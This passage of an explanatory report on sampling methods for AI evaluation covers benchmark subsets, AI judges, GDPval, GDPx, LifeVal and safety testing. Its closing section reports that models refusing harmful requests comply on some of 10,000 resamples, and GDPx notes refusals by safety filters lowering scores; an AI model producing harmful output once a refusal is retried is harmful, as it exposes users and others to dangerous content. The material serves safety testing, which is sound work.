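Choosing one item to represent a group causes a different error. Items that every old model failed look identical in the data, whatever made them hard. Suppose a set of 1,000 has 400 such items and the method keeps one to represent them. A new model that can solve half of the 400 gets credit for either all of them or none, so its predicted score is wrong by 20 points either way. Choosing the most informative items doesn't help, because the items that best separated the old models are too easy for the new one. If they are three units below its level, each carries about 1/23 as much information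 as a well-matched item.

The correction in the last row of the table worked better. It starts with the plain average of a random subset and uses old models' results to predict how the new model will do on every item. If the drawn items are predicted to be easier than the rest, it lowers the score. Bad predictions make the correction less useful, but they do not pull the estimate towards the old models' scores as more items are drawn. For stronger models, the corrected score beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only slightly, and the advantage almost disappeared with 200 items.

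Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the plain average beats every other method when it uses twice as many items. Their average results support this for stronger models but not for similar ones, where the plain average of 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points and a regression on 50 had an error of 2.9.

### How many items a ranking needs

Errors in scores alone don't show whether a subset is good enough for comparing models, because a method that underestimates every new model by ten points still ranks them correctly. Yauney and colleagues measured rankings directly, using results from 470 models on three benchmarks and 366 on MMLU. For each subset, they found the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which the subset ranked the better model first at least 80% of the time.

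With ten items, random selection could reliably rank models on MMLU only if they were at least 20 points apart, and tinyBenchmarks only if they were at least 12.5 points apart. The best method, Anchor Points, groups items on which earlier models had similar levels of confidence and keeps one from each group. Even so, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. With about 250 items, random selection did roughly as well as the other methods, and all of them could rank models two points apart.

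Anchor Points became the worst method at 1,000 items. At that size, almost half of its groups contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the groups held half of the benchmark, so a few items represented many others.

Models of the same size often score too close together for a small test set to rank them reliably. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no method could reliably rank pairs less than five points apart, and about half of the pairs were that close. With 1,000 items, 21% of the pairs were still too close for most methods to rank reliably.

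Putting the better model first 80% of the time is also a fairly loose standard. It requires a true gap of about 0.84 standard errors, whereas detecting a significant difference with 80% power requires 2.80. For the same gap, the stricter standard requires about eleven times as many items. Yauney and colleagues split their models at random, so their figures don't show how well a chosen subset would rank models stronger than all those used to build it.

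### Estimating ability across many benchmarks

If models' results on different benchmarks are correlated, a few items from some benchmarks may be enough to predict the rest of the results. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the method to 55 models and tested it on the other ten.

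Their statistical model is a form of item response theory in which every item draws on one general ability and, to varying degrees, on three others. After each answer, a program picks the item that should most improve the predictions for the target tasks. Across 112 tasks that the new AI model had not attempted, the average prediction error was below 7 points with 16 items and below 6 with 128.

They also accounted for the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, that each item uses. A table problem from one benchmark can use 60 times as many tokens as a question about world religions. Dividing each item's information by its expected length in tokens reduced the total needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

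These savings depend on the common factor. The fitting procedure favours explanations that use only the general ability, which makes estimates from very few items more stable. That is sensible if one underlying ability drives most results. The other possibility Epoch AI raised is that scores are correlated only because companies work on many subjects at once. If so, a company that neglected one subject would produce a model that breaks the pattern.

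The 112 tasks were new to the ten test models, but the method had already used results from the other 55 models to estimate the difficulty of the tasks' items, so it can't predict results on a task that no model has been tested on. Krumdick and colleagues also left models built for extended reasoning out of the main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested similar results for them.

Other recent work tries to make such predictions with less complete data, or to estimate how reliable they are. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) combines stored answers from models that did not all attempt the same questions, and tests predictions using as few as one new question. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on 133 benchmarks and estimates the reliability of each prediction from the disagreement between predictors and from features of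 the benchmark and model. An evaluator could use these estimates to decide which benchmarks to run in full.

### More data from a biased sample

A random subset gives a valid margin of error without assumptions about how new models resemble old ones. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) therefore argue in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that evaluators should start from a probability sample. Their argument also applies to products in use, where people often choose conversations to review because of a complaint or an automatic flag rather than at random.

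Kawano and colleagues showed the danger using PRISM, a collection of conversations with 21 language models. Its 1,500 participants rated 68,371 responses for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 100, so the true averages are known. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which responses that a participant had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the 95% intervals narrowed but the bias did not shrink, so the intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

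The distortion was tiny by the usual measure. With 5% of the responses in the sample, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was in the sample was only 0.029 in size. A formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gives the resulting error in the average:

error = *r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *s*

Here *r* is that correlation, *f* is the share of the population in the sample and *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings. For *r* = 0.029 and *f* = 0.05, the error is 0.126*s*. This equals the standard error of a simple random sample of about 63 ratings, although the biased sample had about 3,400.

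Adding an AI model's predictions for every response, including those without a human rating, doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluator uses the rated responses to correct the predictions. If those responses are unusual, the correction is wrong too.

With a random sample, such predictions can help a great deal, especially for small strata. Kawano and colleagues sampled 10% of 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types, about 27 questions per type, and estimated one model's accuracy on each type. Plain averages had a typical error of 8.2 points. They then moved each estimate towards the value expected from earlier models' pass rates on every question and from related tasks. This reduced the error to 5.9 points, roughly what doubling the sample would have done.

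The more uncertain a task's own score is, the further its estimate moves toward the expected value. If *v* is the variance of true task scores around their expected values and *u* is the sampling variance of one task's own score, that score gets a weight of *v*/(*v* + *u*) and the expected value gets the rest. For example, if true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points around their expected values and a task's own score has a standard error of 8 points, that score gets a weight of 36/(36 + 64), or 36%.

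### Testing until the answer is precise enough

An evaluator can also start with a few random items, add more, and stop when the result is clear. This saves many items when the systems' scores are far apart. If two systems' results differ on about 30% of items, the formula for a fixed sample gives roughly 60 items to detect a 20-point gap and more than 23,000 to detect a one-point gap. Ling and colleagues note that comparing models with similar scores may take almost the full benchmark.

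The usual 95% interval is not valid when an evaluator checks the results repeatedly and may stop early, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. If an evaluator compares two equal systems, checks at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, the risk of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%. A confidence sequence avoids this by using a series of intervals wide enough that, 95% of the time, all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can then check after every item and stop at any point.

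*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows how to combine such a rule with strata. Suppose liability claims make up 5% of the insurer's claims but 20% of the claims it samples. The insurer multiplies each liability result by 5/20 and adjusts the other types in the same way, so that the average reflects the real mix of claims. One confidence sequence can then cover the overall difference between two assistants.

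Guaranteeing an interval for every stratum takes many more items. In Hait's simplest case, with *J* equal strata, building the overall interval from separate ones makes it at least √*J* times as wide, so detecting the same gap takes about *J* times as many items, or 14 times as many for a benchmark with 14 subjects. The guarantee also changes the best balance. When items cost the same and the intervals depend only on the range of possible scores, the number of items in a stratum should be proportional to the stratum's share raised to the power 2/3. For the help-desk assistant, with 90% billing questions and 10% technical faults, this divides 200 items into 162 and 38.

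Some methods also use a model's answers so far to choose the next item, as Krumdick and colleagues did. Ling and colleagues point out that models then take different tests, which makes the models harder to compare directly, and that testing in steps takes longer than running everything at once. They recommend keeping a complete log of the items each model received.

### When an AI model marks the answers

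Many open-ended benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which adds an error that more items cannot reduce. For example, the judge may consistently favour one system's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this error with about 350,000 judgments, in which nine AI judges scored answers from dozens of systems from 0 to 5.

Anand defines reliability as the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited items, it can't exceed

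*S*/(*S* + *J*)

where *S* is the variance between systems and *J* is the variance from judges' preferences for particular systems. The number of items doesn't appear. On MT-Bench, a well-known set of conversation tasks, this limit was 0.60 for the full panel and 0.80 for the six current judges. The other three judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, so the higher figure is the better guide for anyone choosing judges today. The limits on the other three sets of items were between 0.83 and 0.93 with the current judges.

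Adding a second judge can improve reliability more than lengthening the test. With MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges scoring 30 items were as reliable as one judge scoring 77. Better instructions can help even more. On the same prompts, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 18 judges with a generic scoring guide, but 3 with MT-Bench's instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers.

Asking the judge which of two answers is better nearly removed the limit, raising it to 0.99 in a test with 11 systems. But the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same answer shown second, so evaluators should have the judge compare each pair in both orders. They should also check that repeated judgments are new. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of an earlier response, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

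### Where a small chosen set is enough

A small chosen set is most useful for a narrow comparison that the evaluator repeats often. For example, an insurer with 2,000 randomly drawn claims might pick the 50 that best predicted how earlier versions of its assistant scored on the full set. It could run those 50 every night to catch large drops between similar versions, and check the result on the full set before each release. If it moves to a much stronger model, it should return to random draws until it has enough new results to refit the method.

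For a general ranking, 10 or 20 chosen items can distinguish models that are far apart. When the models are close enough to need 250 items or more, selecting items at random is simpler and works about as well as choosing them.

A small chosen set is poorly suited to profiling general ability. With 16 items for 112 tasks, most tasks have no item of their own, and the predicted score for each is what models with similar results usually achieve. A prediction from GPT-5's other results, for example, would probably have missed its zero on long-term memory storage. Even a few random items per task may not be enough if the evaluator pulls the estimates towards the expected scores. If a task's own score gets the 36% weight from the earlier example, a model that scores 20% where 60% is expected would be reported as scoring about 46%. An evaluator who wants to find unusual weaknesses has to test each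 ability with enough items for its own score to count.

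## Test items compared with real work, daily life and product use

To find what a benchmark leaves out, evaluators need information from outside it, such as a company's records of how customers use a product or government statistics on jobs. They can use this information to choose items and weights, or to check a set that someone else built.

### Drawing test items from product records

In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for deciding whether an AI product is accurate enough to release. The people who will rely on the product first set a minimum, such as a fraud detector catching 95% of fraudulent transactions. The evaluator then asks an expert in the field which features of the data may affect the results, such as transaction type or region, and uses them to divide the data into strata. As in the insurance example,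 the evaluator samples at random within each stratum, in proportion to its share of the historical data.

After running the product on these items, the evaluator resamples the results 1,000 times to get a 95% bootstrap interval. The last step turns the interval into a single number:

capability index = (score − minimum)/(score − lower end of interval)

An index above 1 means that the whole interval lies above the minimum. Albertini and colleagues call anything above 2 excellent.

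They tried the procedure on two products. One estimates the free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms from photographs, and had to be right at least 70% of the time. It was right on 35 of 42 photographs (83%), with a bootstrap interval from 71.4% to 92.9%. The index was 1.12, and they concluded that the company could consider deploying the product. But bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow on sets this small. The Wilson interval runs from 69.4% to 91.7%, which lowers the index to about 0.96, so the product narrowly fails.

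The index also rises with the number of items, because a larger sample narrows the interval. With four times as many photographs and the same 83% accuracy, the index would be about 2.2, which counts as excellent, although the product would be no better. The index measures how strong the evidence is that the average is above the minimum, not how consistently the product performs.

The other product detects credit card fraud. Its test data contained 9,033 fraudulent transactions among about 109 million, or about one in 12,000, so a simple random sample of 10,000 transactions would contain fewer than one fraudulent transaction on average. An evaluator who can't process the whole log has to treat known fraud as a separate stratum and sample it far more heavily. The model caught 99.1% of the fraud, above the minimum of 98%.

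Neither case study names any strata. For the cargo decks, experts judged that the 42 photographs showed typical conditions. The product's mistakes came from shadows, fog on the camera and containers the same colour as the deck. These would make natural strata, since a set of photographs from one clear week would contain hardly any fog.

### When use changes

Logs contain only past cases. Albertini and colleagues interviewed four AI specialists about their procedure, and one pointed out that stratified sampling can't fix a dataset that was already unrepresentative. Another favoured over-representing fraud because fraudsters keep changing their methods.

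If only the mix of cases changes, the evaluator can reweight the old results without running a new test. Suppose the insurer sells more travel policies, so that travel claims rise from 10% to 25% of the total, while motor falls to 50%, home falls to 20% and liability stays at 5%. With the pass rates from the earlier table, the assistant's overall accuracy drops from 82% to 78%. However, the margin of error grows from 5.0 points to 6.6, because the proportional set had only 20 travel claims and they now count for a quarter of the result.

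Reweighting assumes the pass rate within each type stays the same. If the new travel policies cover things the old ones did not, the insurer needs to sample new travel claims.

The evaluator also has to choose the right log to sample from. Suppose staff give the assistant only the 60% of claims that look simple and handle the rest themselves. If the assistant decides 95% of the simple claims correctly and would decide 62.5% of the others correctly, its accuracy on all claims would be 82%, but a sample from its own log would show about 95%. If the insurer plans to let the assistant decide every claim, it needs to estimate the lower figure by sampling from all the claims it received.

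### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

For general ability, the nearest equivalent to a claims database is a government's description of the jobs people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared such data with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions, such as opening files or filling in web forms, to finish a task.

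They built two classifications from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. One divides work into 23 job families, such as management and legal work, and then into occupations and tasks. The other divides it into 41 skills, such as getting information. GPT-5 assigned a sample of tasks from each benchmark to categories in both classifications. When two people checked 90 of the tasks, agreement was about 90%.

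Wang and colleagues calculated that the 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the job classification and 85.4% of the skills. These percentages match 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. The first figure therefore appears to count whole families rather than the hundreds of occupations inside them, in which case one bookkeeping task would count as covering all of business and finance.

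A larger benchmark doesn't necessarily cover more. WorkArena, with 16,833 office tasks, covered 6 of the 23 families, while OpenAI's GDPval covered 11 with 220 tasks.

To save computing, Wang and colleagues classified only a sample of the 72,342 tasks. They drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage, much as linguists test a corpus for closure. WorkArena contributed 300 tasks. Shuffling the task order hardly changed the coverage or the stopping point. This stopping rule finds common categories but can miss rare ones. If one WorkArena task in 1,000 involved legal work, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 26% chance of including any.

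The balance of the benchmarks was much worse than their coverage. Computing and mathematical jobs make up 7.6% of US employment but dominate the benchmarks. Several other job families hardly appear, even though they involve mostly digital work that an AI agent could in principle do.

| Job family | Digital share of its work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
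| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues compared the benchmarks with both employment and total pay (the number of workers times the median salary). The choice of measure affects which gaps look largest. Managers are well paid, so the shortage of management tasks looks worse by pay than by headcount. The shortage of personal care tasks looks worse by headcount, because pay in that field is low.

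In their analysis, benchmark tasks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how much the skill matters in it. If all 41 skills had equal shares, each would have 2.4%, so both skills are about as common as the average one. The imbalance arises because many benchmark tasks use these two skills and few involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

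### GDPval and the weight of an occupation

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on work that people are paid to do. It covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, these are "predominantly digital" jobs, roughly those in which people can do at least 60% of their tasks on a laptop. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, such as writing a report on buying new rifles for a police department. Other experts compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which, and judged which was better or whether they were equally good.

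The full set has 1,320 tasks, an average of 30 per occupation, and the public set has 220, an average of five. An industry's contribution to GDP therefore affects whether its occupations are included, but not their weight in the average score. If every occupation has the same number of tasks, each accounts for 1/44, or 2.3%, of that score.

Weighting by employment or pay can give a very different result. Suppose a benchmark covers two occupations, clerks and lawyers. There are a million clerks earning $50,000 each and 100,000 lawyers earning $150,000 each. A model does acceptable work on 80% of the clerks' tasks and 40% of the lawyers'.

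| Weights | Clerks | Lawyers | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Number of workers | 91% | 9% | 76% |
| Total pay | 77% | 23% | 71% |

Weighting occupations by number of workers suits estimates of how much of people's work AI could do, and weighting them by pay suits estimates of that work's value. Equal weights are hard to defend as a measure of the economy, but they suit a profile of separate occupations. But five tasks are far too few to judge one occupation, because at a pass rate around 50% the margin of error is more than 40 points either way.

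The weights also apply only to occupations, not to the tasks within them. Experts chose the tasks by judgement rather than at random from a working week, so a lawyer's five tasks might all involve writing documents, although much of the job consists of phone calls.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, which has 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. Its tasks take an expert a median of 4.0 hours and come with a median of six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for GDPval. Together, the two sets cover 80 occupations, or about 8% of the 1,016 in the study by Wang and colleagues. *Joules-to-GDP* states that GDPWorks is not a GDP-weighted sample, so adding it to GDPval covers more occupations but does not bring the weighting closer to that of the economy.

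### GDPx and the choice of fields

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers semiconductors and AI, published a rival to GDPval called GDPx on 2 November 2026. It gives equal weight to eleven fields, including chip design, security, biology, trading, software, law and finance. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, SemiAnalysis left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI to earn its first large revenues elsewhere. GDPx is therefore based on a forecast of where AI will make money rather than on the present economy, which GDPval samples, and an insurer would learn little from its results.

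SemiAnalysis criticises GDPval mainly for giving the model every detail it needs in the prompt. In real jobs, finding that information is often a large part of the work. In GDPx's finance tasks, the model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Tasks have a default time limit of eight hours. SemiAnalysis also objects to GDPval's scoring because human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks.

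The best score on GDPx was 12%, while LLM Reference lists a score of 84.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The gap reflects scoring methods as well as difficulty, because GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, while GDPx scores each task on its own. A professional compared with another professional would score about 50% on GDPval if graders favored each equally often. Finding a professional's score on GDPx would require having professionals do the tasks.

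Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, shows that the choice of fields can change the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. If security, biology and alignment are excluded, GPT-6 Astra comes first. SemiAnalysis attributes the change to safety filters, which lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in those three fields.

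Whether to include those fields depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A biology company that wants to buy a model should count a refusal as a failure, because its work won't get done, but someone who wants to know what the underlying model can do should not.

Every model scored zero in law, so that field didn't affect the ranking. Finance helped only Gemini 4 Carbon, the one model to score above zero there. Opus 5.5, which scored zero in both, averaged about 14.7% over the other nine fields. The tasks in law and finance are too hard for current models, so the scores can't be used to tell which of the models that scored zero is closest to managing them.

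Fourteen companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks. They presumably know how to write hard, realistic ones, but a developer may have bought similar tasks from one of them and trained its model on them, giving that model an advantage on part of the test. SemiAnalysis accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks at the first attempt, which doesn't address this risk.

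### LifeVal and help with daily life

Most of what people do is not paid work. On the same day as GDPx, OpenAI announced LifeVal, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding a kindergarten after a move. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes how OpenAI built it. OpenAI began with two surveys of how people spend their time, the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study. It couldn't weight tasks directly by time spent, because sleeping and eating rank near the top and an AI system can't do either for anyone, so it asked people where they would like help from an AI assistant.

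The survey behind OpenAI's LifeVal benchmark covered 3,995 people. The benchmark includes care, health, education, household paperwork, personal finance, shopping and government services, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, a Chinese report. That report describes the respondents as demographically representative, but OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026), that the feedback came from ChatGPT users. A sample can match the population by age and sex and still consist entirely of users, and people who have never tried such a product may want help with quite different things.

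About 100 users then wrote the tasks and the scoring guides, and each had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like. Someone who proposed a financial planning task, for example, needed several years of experience with a financial adviser. This requirement should improve the scoring guides, but it narrows the range of people who write the tasks. In a random sample of 3,995 people, the share who want help with shopping would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The tasks come from a group about a fortieth of that size, chosen for knowledge rather than at random.

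GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on LifeVal, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI says it has used the benchmark for the past year to improve its models as well as to measure them, so some of the rise may not carry over to everyday tasks outside it. The company has also published results for individual tasks, including 93.1% for the kindergarten task and 98% for organising volunteers before a flood. ETV Bharat reports five of these results, which average about 96%, so they come from the easier end of the benchmark. OpenAI has not released the full task set or the scoring code, so outsiders can't calculate how much each area of life contributes to the 80%.

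### Time spent, help wanted and present use

LifeVal's history shows at least three ways to weight everyday tasks. An evaluator can weight each kind of task by how much time people spend on it, how much they want help with it, or how often they already use AI for it. The next table applies these weights to four kinds of task, using invented figures.

| Kind of task | Time spent | Help wanted | Present use | Assistant's pass rate |
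|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and shopping | 60% | 20% | 15% | 70% |
| Care and health | 30% | 30% | 15% | 60% |
| Forms and finances | 5% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Writing messages | 5% | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| **Overall score** | 67% | 61% | 78.5% | |

The same assistant scores between 61% and 78.5%, depending on the weights. Weights based on present use give the highest score because people in the example mostly use the assistant for what it does well. This will often be true of real products, since people tend to stop asking for things that go wrong.

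The time people spend on a task is a poor measure of how much they would value help with it. Someone may spend only a few hours a year on a tax return and gladly hand it over, but cook every day for pleasure. Asking people directly what they want help with avoids this problem, but they may not know what an assistant could do for them, and they have to imagine wanting it. Data on present use doesn't depend on what people can imagine. Of the three measures, it is the best for a company that wants to know how often its current customers get a good answer, and probably the worst for finding out what else they need.

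*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes a benchmark built by using both the wages of each occupation and the time people spend on everyday activities to identify the most valuable physical actions. Its simulations were selected because they require the abilities those actions need. Putting paid and unpaid work on one scale requires a value for an hour of housework, which neither the wage data nor the time-use survey can supply.

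### OpenAI's records of its own research

A company can also count how often AI completes the tasks that its staff give it. OpenAI has done this for its researchers, who use AI agents to write code and run experiments. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

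OpenAI also broke down the results by kind of work. The table includes two figures from a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
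| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

With differences this large, the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. In an extreme case, a team that at first gave agents only the code in the last row would record a rate of 25%. If monitoring later made up 39% of its tasks, the team would record 46% even if the agents had not improved.

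The actual shift in the mix was probably much smaller, and it may have hidden some of the progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers were giving agents more complex work over the year. If the tasks within each kind also became harder, the figures understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI could remove the effect of a changing mix by calculating a success rate for each kind of task in March and in October, then weighting the kinds by the same shares in both months. To remove the effect of changes within each kind, it would also have to give the new agents some of March's tasks.

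A log records each use, so people who use agents more have more weight in it. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, while researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If tasks cost about the same for both, a researcher at the 90th percentile appears in the log almost ten times as often as the median researcher. The 46% may therefore mostly describe people who have arranged their work around agents. To find the success rate for a typical researcher, OpenAI would have to calculate a rate for each person and average those.

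### Whether benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check

Wang and colleagues think convenience explains the imbalance they found. Benchmark builders prefer work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to score, and programming is both, since a test program can check the code. The study doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, AI researchers know programming better than other jobs, and programming is a large market for their products.

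Naam argues that this preference makes AI look far more capable than it is, and compares METR's time horizon with data from inside AI companies. Naam estimates that agents have an 80% chance of completing real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale for the same period are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

A rough check using OpenAI's published success rates supports the 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's curve matches their success rates of 46% and 35% when its slope is about 0.66. That curve gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon because it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

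Part of the gap comes from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times are those of its own experts, correcting for this could shrink the factor of 33 to about three. The gap also looks larger at the 80% standard than it would at the 50% standard, because the curve is so shallow. The remaining gap is consistent with a bias towards tidy tasks, but it is much smaller than a factor of 33.

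TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's success rates between August and October as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures don't fit the simple argument that agents do well only on work that is easy to check, because agents should then do better at writing code than at explaining things. Communication may score well partly because people judge it more leniently than code is graded by automated tests. Still, a benchmark made entirely of OpenAI's infrastructure work would understate what agents achieve across the tasks its researchers give them.

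Builders can include work that no program can score, as GDPval and LifeVal do, but they then depend on people's judgement. If two experts agree only 71% of the time, many verdicts from a single expert are close to arbitrary. Using more experts per task would reduce that noise, but at considerable cost. Including such tasks therefore makes the results cover a wider range of work but also makes them less precise.

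Company logs avoid the bias towards checkable tasks, because people delegate whatever they find useful. One objection to Naam is that logs are also selective, since they contain only what people chose to delegate. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. The overall success rate therefore provides little evidence about how well agents plan or do any other work that researchers kept for themselves.

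Suppose the researchers delegate 60% of their two-to-four-hour tasks and the agents succeed at 46% of those. The agents' success rate on all such tasks could then be anywhere from 28%, if they would fail every task that wasn't delegated, to 68%, if they would succeed at every one. OpenAI could narrow this range by drawing 100 of the remaining tasks at random, giving them to agents, and having the researchers judge the results. The margin of error from those 100 tasks would be largest if the agents passed about half of them, and even then it would be only about four percentage points on the overall rate.

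## Sampling for safety evaluations

Suppose the insurer's assistant sends one customer's medical details to another in one claim in 10,000. The insurer can then expect about four incidents a year among its 40,000 claims. A random test set of 200 claims has only a 2% chance of including such an incident, and the fault lowers the assistant's average score by 0.01 percentage points.

People who evaluate safety therefore often need something other than an average, such as how often a rare failure happens, which kind of request gets the worst responses, or whether a failure can happen at all.

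| Question | Suitable sample | Conclusion if no failures turn up |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it happen in use? | Large random sample of use | An upper limit on the overall rate |
| Which kind of request is worst? | Equal numbers of each kind | An upper limit for each kind |
| Can it happen at all? | Deliberate search for hard cases | This search did not find it |

### The rule of three

If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

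(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 200 claims produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 600 incidents a year for the insurer. If 1,000 trials produce none, the upper bound is 0.3%, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

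A system's true failure rate must be far below the limit for it to pass such a test reliably. A system with a rate of half the limit has only a 22% chance of finishing the test without a failure, and one with a rate of a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance.

Language models receive billions of requests a day, so even very low rates of harmful output matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces harmful output once in a million requests and receives a million requests a day. It will average one harmful output a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Showing that a model's rate is that low would take three million trials with no harmful output.

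### Repeated prompts and changes in use

The rule assumes independent trials. If 1,000 trials consist of 50 variants of each of 20 prompts, and all variants of a prompt succeed or fail together, the evaluator effectively has 20 trials and a bound of about 14%. With a correlation of 0.1 between variants, the design effect is 5.9, which leaves about 170 effective trials and a bound of roughly 1.8%. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, so they have to take it from earlier systems or assume a cautious value.

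The bound also applies only to the population that the test samples. Suppose people who intend to misuse a system write 1% of the test prompts but 5% of the prompts it receives in use. A test of 1,000 prompts contains about ten of theirs, so even if the system never fails the test, its failure rate on such prompts could be up to roughly 30%. At that rate, these prompts alone would produce an overall failure rate of 1.5% in use, five times the test's bound of 0.3%.

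In general, the evaluator can divide each kind of prompt's share of use by its share of the test, then multiply the bound by the largest result. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends explicit safety multipliers for going from a benchmark to deployment, and this is one way to choose them. No multiplier works for a kind of prompt that the test omits. If that kind makes up 1% of use, the overall failure rate could be 1% even after 300,000 trials without a failure.

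The same arithmetic shows how to divide trials among strata. Suppose one kind of request makes up 90% of use, another makes up 10%, and none of 1,000 trials fails. With a proportional split, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% overall but 3% for the rarer kind. With an equal split, it is 0.6% for each kind and 0.54% overall. As with pass rates, the proportional split is better for an overall figure, and the equal split for the worst category.

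### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model may refuse a dangerous request many times and then comply. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then 10,000 with the usual randomness.

| Model | Harmful answer on the single run | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
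| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that gave only harmless answers would appear to fail on about 63% of requests. Olmo's rate of 17.9% implies that the judge wrongly flagged Olmo's answers far less often than that, but its error rate on the other models could be different.

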